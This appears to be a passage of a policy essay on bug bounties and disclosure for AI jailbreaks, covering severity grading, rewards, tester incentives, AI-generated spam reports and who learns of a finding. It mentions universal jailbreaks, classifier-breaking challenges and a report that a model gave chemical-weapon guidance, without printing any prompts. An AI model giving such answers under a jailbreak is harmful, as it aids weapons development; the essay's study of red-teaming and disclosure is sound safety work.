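Both companies mostly assess capability gain in advance, when they write their questions. A good question has an answer that would help an attacker and is hard to find elsewhere. This makes the bounties simpler to run than the CJS scale, but the questions can go out of date. If an answer became widely available, a tester could still earn credit for extracting it unless the developer replaced the question.

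Organisations also differ on how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. In 2025 Anthropic described the most concerning jailbreaks as those that get detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from Gleave's organisation, requires success on more than three quarters of harmful requests. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest, entrants had to get all five answers. A technique that worked on seven questions out of ten would meet Anthropic's standard of "most" but not FAR.AI's threshold, and one that worked on four out of five would meet both but fall short in OpenAI's contest.

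The published terms of the two biology bounties include nothing like Anthropic's axes for ease of weaponization or discoverability. A technique that takes a minute to copy might therefore get the same grade as one that takes a week of expert work, if both produce equally good answers.

### Developers as judges of their own failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to grade findings too low. Companies like to advertise that their models have withstood attacks by outsiders, and admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. They also say that a finding one developer considers extremely severe might barely interest another. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to an established testing organisation but still dispute the severity of its findings.

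This argument rests on incentives and the experience of two people who report jailbreaks, so it doesn't establish how often developers grade too low. In the Fable case, the developer called the finding minor, and the outside expert who read the report was even less worried. Testers have incentives too, since a higher grade may bring them more money and attention. The stronger objection to self-grading is that nobody else can tell whether a low grade is honest. Anthropic may have been right about Amazon's report, but it had no trusted independent grade to show the government.

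A shared scale solves only part of this problem. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor but criticises Anthropic for trying to write rules for the whole industry. The newsletter Resilient Cyber warns that a scale owned by AI developers will lack credibility. It would prefer one owned by an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing its own AI scoring system. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. The Frontier Model Forum represents more than one company, but its members include AI developers, who could still apply its scale to their own models.

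Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric that is detailed enough for an expert to check whether a finding qualifies as severe. Ideally, testers who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the case in published totals, so a company that repeatedly graded findings too low would damage its reputation.

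The bounty programme 0DIN publishes its grading formula. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores each technique out of 10, with 40% of the weight on how many models and vendors it affects, 30% on how well it adapts to different subjects and 30% on how dangerous the output is. A technique that scored zero for models and vendors but full marks for everything else would get 6. One that produced harmless output but had full marks for everything else would get 7, although 0DIN also tests the content before it accepts a submission. Because the formula is public, testers can dispute this ranking.

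Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a biology rubric secret. Graders need a list of the essential details of a correct answer to judge accuracy, and that list could help someone make a weapon. Testers who saw the rubric could also learn to produce answers that include the expected terms but aren't useful. If the questions leaked, the developer might block those requests and leave similar ones open, which would make the bounty a poor test of the safeguards.

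A developer could publish the number of questions a technique must answer, the weight given to detail and accuracy, and a general description of each grade, while keeping the questions and model answers confidential. An independent expert could see the confidential material under an NDA. Anthropic has already published this kind of outline for cyber jailbreaks, so its reasons for withholding one for biology would have to be specific to biology.

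A developer should leave an unfixed critical jailbreak out of its published totals until it is repaired, because announcing it would encourage attackers to look for it. Totals based only on appeals could also mislead, because testers rarely appeal a grade they think is too high. If an independent expert raised 30 grades out of 100 appeals, the developer might be biased, or testers might only have correctly picked out its honest mistakes. The evidence of bias would be much stronger if the expert also regraded a random sample of undisputed findings and raised far more grades than they lowered.

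## How testers are paid and how worthless reports are kept out

After grading a finding, a developer decides what to pay for it. The largest offers are for ordinary software bugs. Since November 2026, OpenAI's security bounty has offered base rewards of up to $30,000 for a critical vulnerability in its main products and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, as Help Net Security reported. Bonuses can raise the larger sum to about $172,000, although Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* says that OpenAI gave this figure as an illustration and hasn't paid it to anyone.

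Flaws in a model's behaviour earn less. OpenAI pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in its biology bounty, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000. Google's maximum for AI flaws is $20,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's public safety bounty seems to pay at most $7,500, though the only source is Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a digest of a press report. Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest offered a pool of $300,000 for many contestants.

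### What each payment scheme encourages

The simplest scheme is a single prize for the first full success. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break the safety classifiers that guard its Claude models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. A prize like this caps the developer's payout and encourages testers to work quickly, but it gives them little reason to report a partial success or to continue once somebody has won. In its biology bounty, OpenAI partly addresses this by offering smaller awards for partial successes, at its discretion.

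Anthropic's current bounty pays on a sliding scale, which gives testers a reason to submit an imperfect jailbreak and to improve the answers it produces. This incentive works best if testers can estimate what a finding will earn, but they can't see the rubric.

OpenAI's security bounty multiplies the base reward for behaviour the company wants. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists a multiplier of 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, with a further bonus for loyal participants. OpenAI's example of a $100,000 reward rising to $171,925 implies that the loyalty multiplier is also 1.15. The same three multipliers raise the $30,000 base to about $51,577, OpenAI's example reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. That flaw would previously have earned $6,500.

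A contest with a prize pool and a leaderboard rewards persistence, since a contestant who loses one challenge can still do well overall. Gray Swan released new attack scenarios every week until 2 November, so latecomers still had fresh targets. The pay can be poor. Kameron Bettridge, the security engineer who entered more than 1,000 of Gray Swan's challenges, earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge.

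Contractors are paid for their time, so they can spend a week on an attack that fails, and report that it failed, without losing income. Those reports help a developer judge how strong its safeguards are, but paying for time costs more than paying prizes. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on Anthropic's 2025 challenge. At $50 an hour, the same amount of contract work would have cost $185,000, more than three times what Anthropic paid in prizes.

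Some programmes offer only credit, or nothing. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks, for example, is unpaid. Unpaid programmes suit people who would have looked for flaws anyway, and remove the financial reason to invent them.

### The tester's decision

A tester can compare the likely benefits of a programme with what they would give up to join it. Taking part is worthwhile if

*p* × *R* + *b* > *h* × *c* + *A*

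where *p* is the chance of winning, *R* the reward, *b* the value of reputation and other benefits besides money, *h* the hours of work, *c* the value of an hour and *A* the value of the best alternative, such as publishing the finding or selling it.

Suppose a tester thinks they have a 2% chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 and would need 40 hours to try. They value their time at $50 an hour and have no good alternative, so *A* is zero. The expected reward is $1,000 and the time costs $2,000. Taking part makes sense only if reputation, enjoyment and other benefits are worth more than $1,000 to them. The money alone would justify the attempt only if *p* were above 4%.

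These numbers are only illustrative, but the inequality helps explain why rewards have risen. If better safeguards halve a tester's chance of success, the developer has to double the reward to keep the expected payment the same. Anthropic's maximum reward rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025, and later to $35,000.

For many testers, *b* is probably large. *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025), which reports on a PLOS One study of people who try to make language models fail, describes their motives as curiosity and creativity rather than profit or malice. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites similar evidence from software, an analysis of more than 3,800 monthly records of HackerOne programmes in which larger bounties typically attracted few additional reports. The data end around 2020, before AI tools changed the work.

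Nondisclosure agreements make *b* smaller and *A* larger. Anthropic's testers can say they take part in its bounty, but they need permission to describe what they found, so they can't easily use a clever jailbreak to impress an employer. They also give up the attention that publishing the jailbreak would bring. Selling a flaw is a stronger temptation in software. According to research that Oyama and colleagues cite, underground markets pay about as much as legitimate bounties for software exploits, or more. It isn't clear that jailbreaks fetch comparable prices.

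When only the first person to find a working attack is paid, *p* also depends on how many other people enter. Suppose *N* people enter, each has an independent 2% chance of finding a working attack, and everyone who finds one is equally likely to be first. Each entrant's chance of winning is then [1 − 0.98^*N*] ÷ *N*.

| Entrants | Chance that someone succeeds | Each entrant's chance of the prize | Expected share of $50,000 |
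|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | $1,000 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.8% | $915 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.87% | $434 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 0.33% | $166 |

Each additional entrant helps the developer by making it more likely that someone finds the flaw, but also lowers the other entrants' expected reward. With 300 entrants, the tester in the earlier example would need *b* to be worth more than $1,834. A developer can partly avoid this problem by paying for every distinct technique, as Anthropic does now.

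A popular contest can pay little per hour. In the 2025 challenge, Anthropic gave out $55,000 for roughly 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour. Four winning entries, one from a team of two, shared the money, and the other 335 participants got nothing. Anthropic had promised only $30,000, or about $8 an hour, but added $25,000 for two entries that hadn't qualified for the advertised prizes.

On average, each participant spent about 11 hours on the challenge and earned $162. If they valued their time at $50 an hour, those hours were worth nearly $550, so the experience itself must have been worth about $380 to them. Many may have valued their time at less, or simply enjoyed themselves. The challenge opened without a cash prize, and Anthropic announced one two days later, so some people were evidently willing to try without pay.

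### Hoarding, duplicates and refusals

A tester who finds a jailbreak may earn more by delaying the report, which leaves the jailbreak open in the meantime. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward in July 2026, the new sum applied to GPT-5.5 as well as the newer GPT-5.6. A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would have been eligible for $25,000 if reported in June, and for $50,000 if held back until after the increase. A tester who expects the reward to double will earn more on average by waiting, unless there is more than a 50% chance that a fix or a rival's report will make the finding worthless first.

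OpenAI handled this better when it raised its security rewards in November. It promised to apply the new rates to reports it hadn't yet paid for and to make up the difference on bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. Its July announcement about the biology bounty didn't include such a promise.

Duplicates are a problem in any bounty that pays only for the first report. They were already increasing in software before AI tools were common. Oyama and colleagues cite a study that found valid but duplicate reports rose disproportionately when more people took up bug hunting during the COVID-19 pandemic, so each researcher could expect to earn less.

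Deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same is harder. Anthropic pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, but two prompts can look different and exploit the same weakness. A narrow definition of a duplicate would let testers collect several rewards for small changes to one technique, while a broad one would let the developer refuse to pay for real discoveries. Testers usually can't check whether a report is a duplicate, because a confidentiality agreement covers everybody else's submissions. When a developer rejects a report as a duplicate, it could at least tell the tester the date it received the earlier one and let an independent expert compare the two.

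Even a new finding may earn nothing, because Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some discretion over what they reward. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI as saying that its public safety bounty pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". With a language model, the two may be hard to tell apart. Discretion can also help testers, as the additional $25,000 in Anthropic's challenge did, but they can't count on it. If the tester in the earlier example expects the developer to refuse 30% of valid findings, *p* falls from 2% to 1.4% and the expected reward falls from $1,000 to $700.

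### Low average payouts

The forum critique alleges that OpenAI's public safety bounty has paid very little. It counts six rewarded flaws since the programme began and an average payout of $250 over the latest three months, which it says is also the minimum. The critique dates the programme from July 2025, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* gives the launch date as 26 March 2026, so the six rewards came over a few months rather than most of a year. The earlier date may come from confusion with OpenAI's first biology contest, which did start in July 2025.

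The other figures are plausible. A few days after the launch, the news site DIGIT found two rewards averaging $500 on the programme's page on Bugcrowd, its host platform. A total of six some weeks or months later is believable. If the minimum reward is $250, a three-month average of $250 means that every reward in those months was the minimum, so the two earlier ones must have fallen outside that period.

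Low averages are normal in bug bounties, because most bugs are minor. DIGIT also reported that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 417 findings, and that the average payout over the previous three months was $590.95. Even before the November increase, exceptional findings could earn up to $100,000. But Punto Informatico reports that the security company Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a serious flaw that exposed private chats.

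The critique's favoured explanation for the low payouts is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. It also suggests that too few people know about the bounty, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects or its reasons for rejecting them. The critique sensibly asks developers to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

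OpenAI's security bounty pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical software flaw, four times the apparent maximum for a safety flaw under its safety bounty. Some testers with the skills to do both will choose the better-paid work, even if a hijacked agent could do as much damage as a software bug.

### The effect of the work on testers

Attacking a chatbot can harm a tester's mental health. The tester often has to play a malicious person convincingly and think of new ways to draw out abusive or violent material, then read the answers closely enough to judge whether the attack worked. Hunting for software bugs seldom involves anything upsetting, and content moderators review harmful material but don't have to help create it.

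The risk of distress depends on the subject and the tester's circumstances. Asking technical questions about biology is probably less distressing than trying to make a model produce sexual abuse or threats aimed at a particular person. An employer can rotate staff between tasks, limit their hours and pay for counselling. Someone entering a bounty from home has no employer to do this, and a confidentiality agreement may make them reluctant to talk about the work with friends. The programme pages for OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties don't mention any support.

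Paying only for success makes these conditions worse, because a tester who stops for the sake of their health is paid nothing for the hours they've already worked. Distress also raises *c*, the cost of each hour in the inequality. If *c* rises from $50 to $70, a 40-hour attempt costs $2,800 instead of $2,000. A developer could offer a modest fee for an agreed number of hours as well as a prize, so that testers who stopped would still be paid something.

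### The flood of AI-generated reports

Rewards also attract people who haven't found anything. Before AI tools, a convincing false report took some effort to write. If someone can now produce one in two minutes and values their time at $50 an hour, each report costs them about $1.67. With a top reward of $10,000, sending the report is worthwhile if it has more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of winning that reward. The recipient may need hours to confirm that the bug doesn't exist.

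This happened to curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, which had run a bounty with HackerOne since April 2019. Curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the bounty would close on 31 January 2026. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems in bad faith.

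Stenberg had tried milder measures first. According to the Linux news site LWN, he added a form question about whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

The effect of the closure is hard to interpret because curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Two weeks later Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that fewer were arriving but some were still AI slop, his term for worthless machine-written reports. The move turned out to be a mistake, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

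Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem by late April, but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all showed signs of AI assistance, and most were very good. About 15% or 16% described a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs.

Much of the decline in worthless reports seems to be due to better AI tools rather than the removal of rewards, since people working on more than two dozen other open-source projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend. The number of reports had also doubled even though curl no longer offered rewards. Curl's maintainers had largely stopped wasting time on false reports, but they had more real ones to handle than before.

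In *Raising the bar*, GitHub complained of a sharp rise in reports that showed no real security impact, and asked for more complete submissions. It kept its bounty programme but split it, from 27 July 2026, into a public part open to anyone and a better-paid VIP part open by invitation, as GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) explains.

| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Public findings needed to qualify as a VIP |
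|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

A researcher needs to meet only one of the four conditions. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that GitHub cut public rewards by at least half at every level, and that critical findings previously earned between $20,000 and more than $30,000. GitHub also limits newcomers to four reports until they have a good enough record on HackerOne.

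The split makes spam less profitable without excluding newcomers, but it also gives researchers a new reason to delay reporting serious flaws. A researcher who has found one critical flaw and two high-severity ones could report the high-severity flaws to GitHub first, qualify as a VIP, and only then report the critical flaw, earning at least $30,000 for it instead of $10,000.

### Other barriers to worthless reports

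Oyama and colleagues list the rules that other platforms and programmes have introduced. Most are recent, and each may deter some honest people too.

| Rule | Example | Honest people it may deter |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration | GitHub requires one for each reported bug | Those who would have to attack a real system to provide it |
| Limit on reports | Immunefi lets new researchers file one a day until their first paid report | Newcomers with several findings |
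| Track record | Node.js, a software project, blocks newcomers without one on HackerOne | Anyone starting out |
| Refundable deposit | Cantina keeps the money if a report is spam or low-effort AI work | Those without spare money or a bank account |
| Withheld payment | Sherlock pays only researchers with enough valid reports | Those who make occasional correct reports |
| Permanent ban | Bugcrowd bans people who mass-submit poor reports | Those whom staff wrongly suspect |

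Bugcrowd announced its bans in March 2026, after its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. Because Bugcrowd hosts OpenAI's public bounties, the bans affect reports of AI flaws as well as conventional bugs.

The demand for a working demonstration has already left some reports unpaid. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but the staff who checked the reports wanted proof that somebody could exploit the keys. Providing it would have meant carrying out a real attack.

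A refundable deposit is better targeted because its cost depends on the quality of the report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deposit is $50 and the platform keeps it for 90% of worthless reports but only 2% of honest ones. The expected cost is then $45 for each worthless report, compared with the $1.67 it took to write, and $1 for each honest one. Cantina returns the deposit when it rejects a report made in good faith, so testers don't lose money for an honest mistake. The weakness is that someone has to judge good faith, and the platform keeps the money when it decides against the tester.

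### What barriers cost the company they protect

Barriers reduce the number of reports a company has to read, but they may also drive away people who would have found serious bugs. Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model of this trade-off, based on an earlier one by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang. It has three steps:

1. The company announces its bounty.
2. Researchers join until the expected payoff for the last one to join only just covers the friction, which is the cost that the platform's rules impose on each of them.
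3. Researchers and attackers race to find the same severe bugs. Each person's chance of being first depends on their own effort compared with that of their rivals.

Attackers don't pay the friction, because they never submit reports. The company's cost is

damage from bugs that attackers find first + bounties paid + *β* × researchers' total search effort

where *β* is the burden of handling the reports that each unit of search effort produces.

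In the main example, stricter rules raise the friction from 0.1285 to 0.1750, in the model's own units, while the bounty stays the same. The number of researchers falls from 25.8 to 8.8. Those who remain face fewer rivals and each search about 17% harder, but total search effort still falls by about 60%, from 9.25 to 3.68, and attackers win more of the races.

If reports cost nothing to handle (*β* = 0), the company's costs rise by 1.18, which is the additional damage minus the saving on bounties. Search effort also falls by about 5.58, which saves the company 5.58*β* in handling costs, so the overall change in cost is 1.18 − 5.58*β*.

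| Burden of handling reports (*β*) | Change in the company's cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | −1.05 |
| 0.6 | −2.17 |

The barrier therefore hurts the company when *β* is below about 0.21 and helps it when *β* is higher. Oyama and colleagues found a positive threshold in all 14 sets of numbers they tried, though in five of those sets the stricter rules drove out every researcher. The threshold was higher for companies that would lose more from a successful attack, so barriers are more likely to hurt these companies.

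In the main example, a company that can keep adjusting its bounty never benefits from the barrier. If it wants fewer researchers, it can pay less, whereas the barrier wastes researchers' time without saving the company anything on each bounty. The platform may not notice the damage, because each remaining researcher's chance of winning a race would rise from 1.69% to 2.30% even as the company became less safe.

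The model contains no spam, a serious limitation that Oyama and colleagues acknowledge. Every report comes from somebody who is really searching, so the model leaves out the main benefit of the rules, which is deterring people who aren't. It shows what is lost when barriers put off honest researchers, but it can't show whether the barriers are worthwhile overall.

The threshold also depends on assumptions that nobody has measured. The main example assumes that attackers gain so much from a bug that they usually find it before researchers do. If attackers come first a more plausible share of the time, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, which makes barriers look better. The damage would also be smaller if researchers and attackers mostly looked for different bugs, and there is some evidence that they do.

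The most practical result is a test a company can apply to its own records. A new rule has certainly helped if it saves more on bounties and report handling than the number of valid severe reports lost multiplied by the cost of a successful attack. A rule that saves $200,000 and loses three such reports passes if an attack would cost $50,000, because the additional damage can't exceed $150,000. If an attack would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive, since attackers might not find any of the three bugs.

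### How far this applies to flaws in models

The evidence from curl and GitHub and the model of friction are all about software bugs. AI developers have the same reasons to worry about worthless reports, but some jailbreak reports should be easier to check. A false bug report can describe a plausible fault in real code, which an expert then has to trace, whereas a jailbreak report contains a prompt that the developer can run. If testers in a bounty use accounts supplied by the developer, the developer may also be able to check its records of the conversation.

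Automatic grading can then remove many failed submissions cheaply. Anthropic used Claude to grade answers in its 2025 challenge. The grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% would have had a different outcome if regraded under better conditions. But the challenge had eight fixed questions, and an open programme that accepts reports of any kind of harm would need more human judgement. An expert may still need to check a detailed answer about biology.

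If reports are easy to check, *β* is low, and Oyama and colleagues find that barriers do the most harm in that case. This is a reason for AI developers to prefer automatic tests to rules that keep out newcomers. People could still use AI tools to swamp a bounty with working jailbreaks that are small variations on one technique. The developer would then have to sort the duplicates, and a deposit would do little to help, since the reports would be neither false nor obviously in bad faith.

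The idea of a race also fits jailbreaks less well. In the software model, attackers can no longer use a bug once a researcher has reported it. A developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many others open, so losing a tester might make less difference to an attacker's chances. On the other hand, the model assumes that the company finds and fixes any bug that an attacker exploits. A developer may not notice when someone uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon, in which case a tester's report is worth more than the model implies.

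The developer also wouldn't bear most of the harm from such a weapon. A company that counted only its own losses could conclude that a strict barrier saved money, even if the barrier had deterred the one tester who would have found the jailbreak.

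## Who is told about a finding, and when

A jailbreak report is usually useful to others besides the developer that receives it. The technique may also work on a rival's model, a government may want to judge the danger, and customers may want to know how well the safeguards hold. But each person who learns of a jailbreak before it is fixed could leak or misuse it. Software security has an established procedure for deciding who learns of a flaw and when. AI developers follow much of it for ordinary bugs in their own systems, but much less of it for jailbreaks.

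### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Coordinated disclosure normally has five steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker.
2. The maker acknowledges the report and checks it.
3. Both sides keep the flaw secret for a limited time, the embargo.
4. The maker releases a fix.
5. The researcher, the maker or both publish an account of the flaw.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers bugs in the company's websites and other systems. Researchers send the steps needed to reproduce the bug and mention any plans to publish. Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, fix confirmed bugs as far as it can and cooperate on publication. It says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

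Researchers must wait for written notice from Anthropic before they tell anyone about a finding, and Anthropic doesn't set a date by which it will give that notice. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, however, Anthropic says it aims to follow the industry's usual 90-day deadline for bugs it finds in other people's software. A deadline puts pressure on the maker because the public will hear about the bug whether or not there is a fix, and researchers who follow Anthropic's own policy can't put that pressure on Anthropic.

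When a bug affects several companies' products, a coordinator can take over notifying them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It accepts reports, arranges fixes and embargoes among the affected companies, and publishes advisories once the fixes are out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this prevents any single company from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

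According to Longpre and colleagues, US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must now have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure. Longpre and colleagues also cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' patches.

Even in software, nondisclosure agreements have begun to weaken these norms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

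### Where jailbreaks disturb the procedure

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they can't fix a flaw without knowing the model's family and version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Claude, for example, comes in several model families and versions, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, its developer platform or other companies' products, such as Cursor. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Some evidence may also be illegal to keep or send, such as sexual images of children produced by a model, and few of the 12 reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed warn reporters about this.

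Checking a report is also less conclusive because models' answers vary randomly. Most developers run their models on their own servers and can change the models without announcing a new version. After such a change, outsiders may be unable to reproduce the flaw or show that the original report was right.

Hosting a model lets its developer protect all users at once, which should allow a shorter embargo. Other software makers usually have to wait for customers to install a patch, and an early announcement endangers those who haven't. The developer of a hosted model can also search its records for earlier uses of the technique. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which gives testers a reason to report quickly. A developer has no such records for models that people have downloaded, and it can't update those copies, so an embargo on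 a jailbreak that works on them has no natural end.

It is harder to tell when a jailbreak has been fixed than when a bug has. Anthropic says the classifier it trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5 blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The model can still produce the blocked answers, and a person who reads about the technique might find a variant that the classifier misses. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If so, an embargo of a few months would often be too short. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

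Publishing a jailbreak is riskier than publishing a software flaw, because the prompt is itself the attack and anybody can paste it into a chat window. A software advisory can tell customers to update without giving them the attack code. The model's answers may also be dangerous, and in biology they stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt. But a published account can leave out both the prompt and the answers. In its proposed severity scale, CNAS treats an openly published prompt as more widely available than an openly published technique. A general description would reveal less than either.

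The last difficulty is finding out who else a flaw affects. Software companies can often check whether their products contain a faulty component, but the surest way to learn whether a jailbreak works on a rival's model is to try it, which may break the rival's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues also found little sign that developers warn one another.

### The terms that testers accept

In its biology bounty, Anthropic forbids testers to disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its express consent. They also need permission to reveal details of the models and safeguards they tested. The company doesn't say that these duties ever expire. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever testers submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them.

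One of the bounty's stated aims is to collect jailbreaks that are already public. Read literally, the rules would stop a tester who submits one from discussing it elsewhere, although everyone else could. Anthropic may not intend this and could easily add an exception for public information.

OpenAI's terms are shorter and at least as broad. For both its 2025 contest and its GPT-5.5 contest, OpenAI stated that "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". Because this includes communications, a tester who thinks OpenAI wrongly rejected a finding can't show anybody the correspondence. When OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026, it said that testers would sign an NDA but didn't say what it would cover, so the terms may have changed.

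Anthropic's unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It requires no NDA, and researchers can publish their findings once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. They are also explicitly free to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report these terms. In its announcements, Anthropic confirms the channel's existence and purpose but doesn't give the disclosure terms. The company has also said it is creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

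Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two Anthropic programmes to outside pressure. Anthropic opened the cyber channel just after the government had forced Fable 5 offline, when the company badly needed to show that it could handle reports. The timing fits, but there may be another reason to treat biology differently. Companies can repair the software that a jailbroken model attacks, but nobody can patch the human body against a new pathogen in the same way. That is a good reason to keep biological answers secret permanently, but a weaker reason to stop a tester from ever saying that a jailbreak existed.

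People outside these programmes have fewer options. Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email, but its 2025 disclosure policy and the security bounty rules it published in May 2026 give different addresses. Neither document has separate disclosure terms for those emails. Anthropic promises in the bounty rules never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, but the bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks, so a biology tester can't safely rely on that promise.

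Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google prefers people to use the reporting tools built into its products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them. They could click "thumbs down" and label an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, with a notice that completing it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither tool had a place to describe how a jailbreak worked.

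SpaceXAI tells people to email reports about its models. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper emailed it a report of a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

That is one report, described by its sender, and xAI may have read it and blocked the technique without telling him. But a sender who hears nothing can't tell whether publishing would be safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may contribute to such silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. That would give any developer a reason to leave reports unanswered, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no evidence that it was xAI's reason.

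### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose a tester discovers on a Monday that one technique gets detailed answers about biological weapons from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. The table shows who would learn of it under each arrangement. The cyber channel wouldn't accept a biological jailbreak, so its row assumes an equivalent technique for cyberattacks that works on Fable 5.

| Route | First to know | Other affected companies | Governments | The public |
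|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-style coordinator | The coordinator | All told at about the same time | When the coordinator tells them | After the fixes, or when the embargo ends |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | OpenAI | If OpenAI tells them or lets the tester do so | If OpenAI tells them or lets the tester do so | If OpenAI publishes or consents |
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Anthropic | If Anthropic tells them or lets the tester do so | If Anthropic considers the jailbreak significant, or consents | If Anthropic publishes or consents |
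| Anthropic's cyber channel | Anthropic | As soon as the tester reports to them | If Anthropic considers the jailbreak significant | On a date coordinated with Anthropic |
| Email to SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, if anyone reads it | Whenever the tester tells them | Whenever the tester tells them | Whenever the tester decides |
| Social media post | Everyone at once | The same day | The same day | The same day |

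If the tester has joined both biology bounties, OpenAI's higher top reward is a reason to report there first. If OpenAI accepts the report and blocks the technique after two weeks, its customers are safer, but the tester still knows of two models that will answer the same questions. Telling Anthropic would mean disclosing a finding that OpenAI's NDA covers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the legal position ambiguous, so a cautious tester would ask OpenAI for permission and wait. Reporting to Anthropic first would create the same problem with telling OpenAI.

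Meanwhile, a malicious person may discover the technique independently. If the chance of this is 1% each week, the chance that it has happened is about 11% after 12 weeks and 41% after a year. The 1% is invented, but any constant risk builds up in this way. Secrecy stops people from copying the tester's work but not from working out the technique alone, and Anthropic and SpaceXAI can't protect their models from an attack they haven't heard of.

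The tester could report the cyber jailbreak to all three companies on the Monday. Each would then have the same chance to fix its model before publication, but the tester would earn nothing from Anthropic and would still depend on the other two to read the report.

### How much secrecy is justified

The argument for secrecy is strongest before a flaw is fixed. A prompt posted on social media can reach thousands of people within hours, some of them with bad intentions, while the developer may need days or weeks to train a new classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks. They accept that NDAs address a serious risk and that nobody should openly publish a powerful jailbreak that still works.

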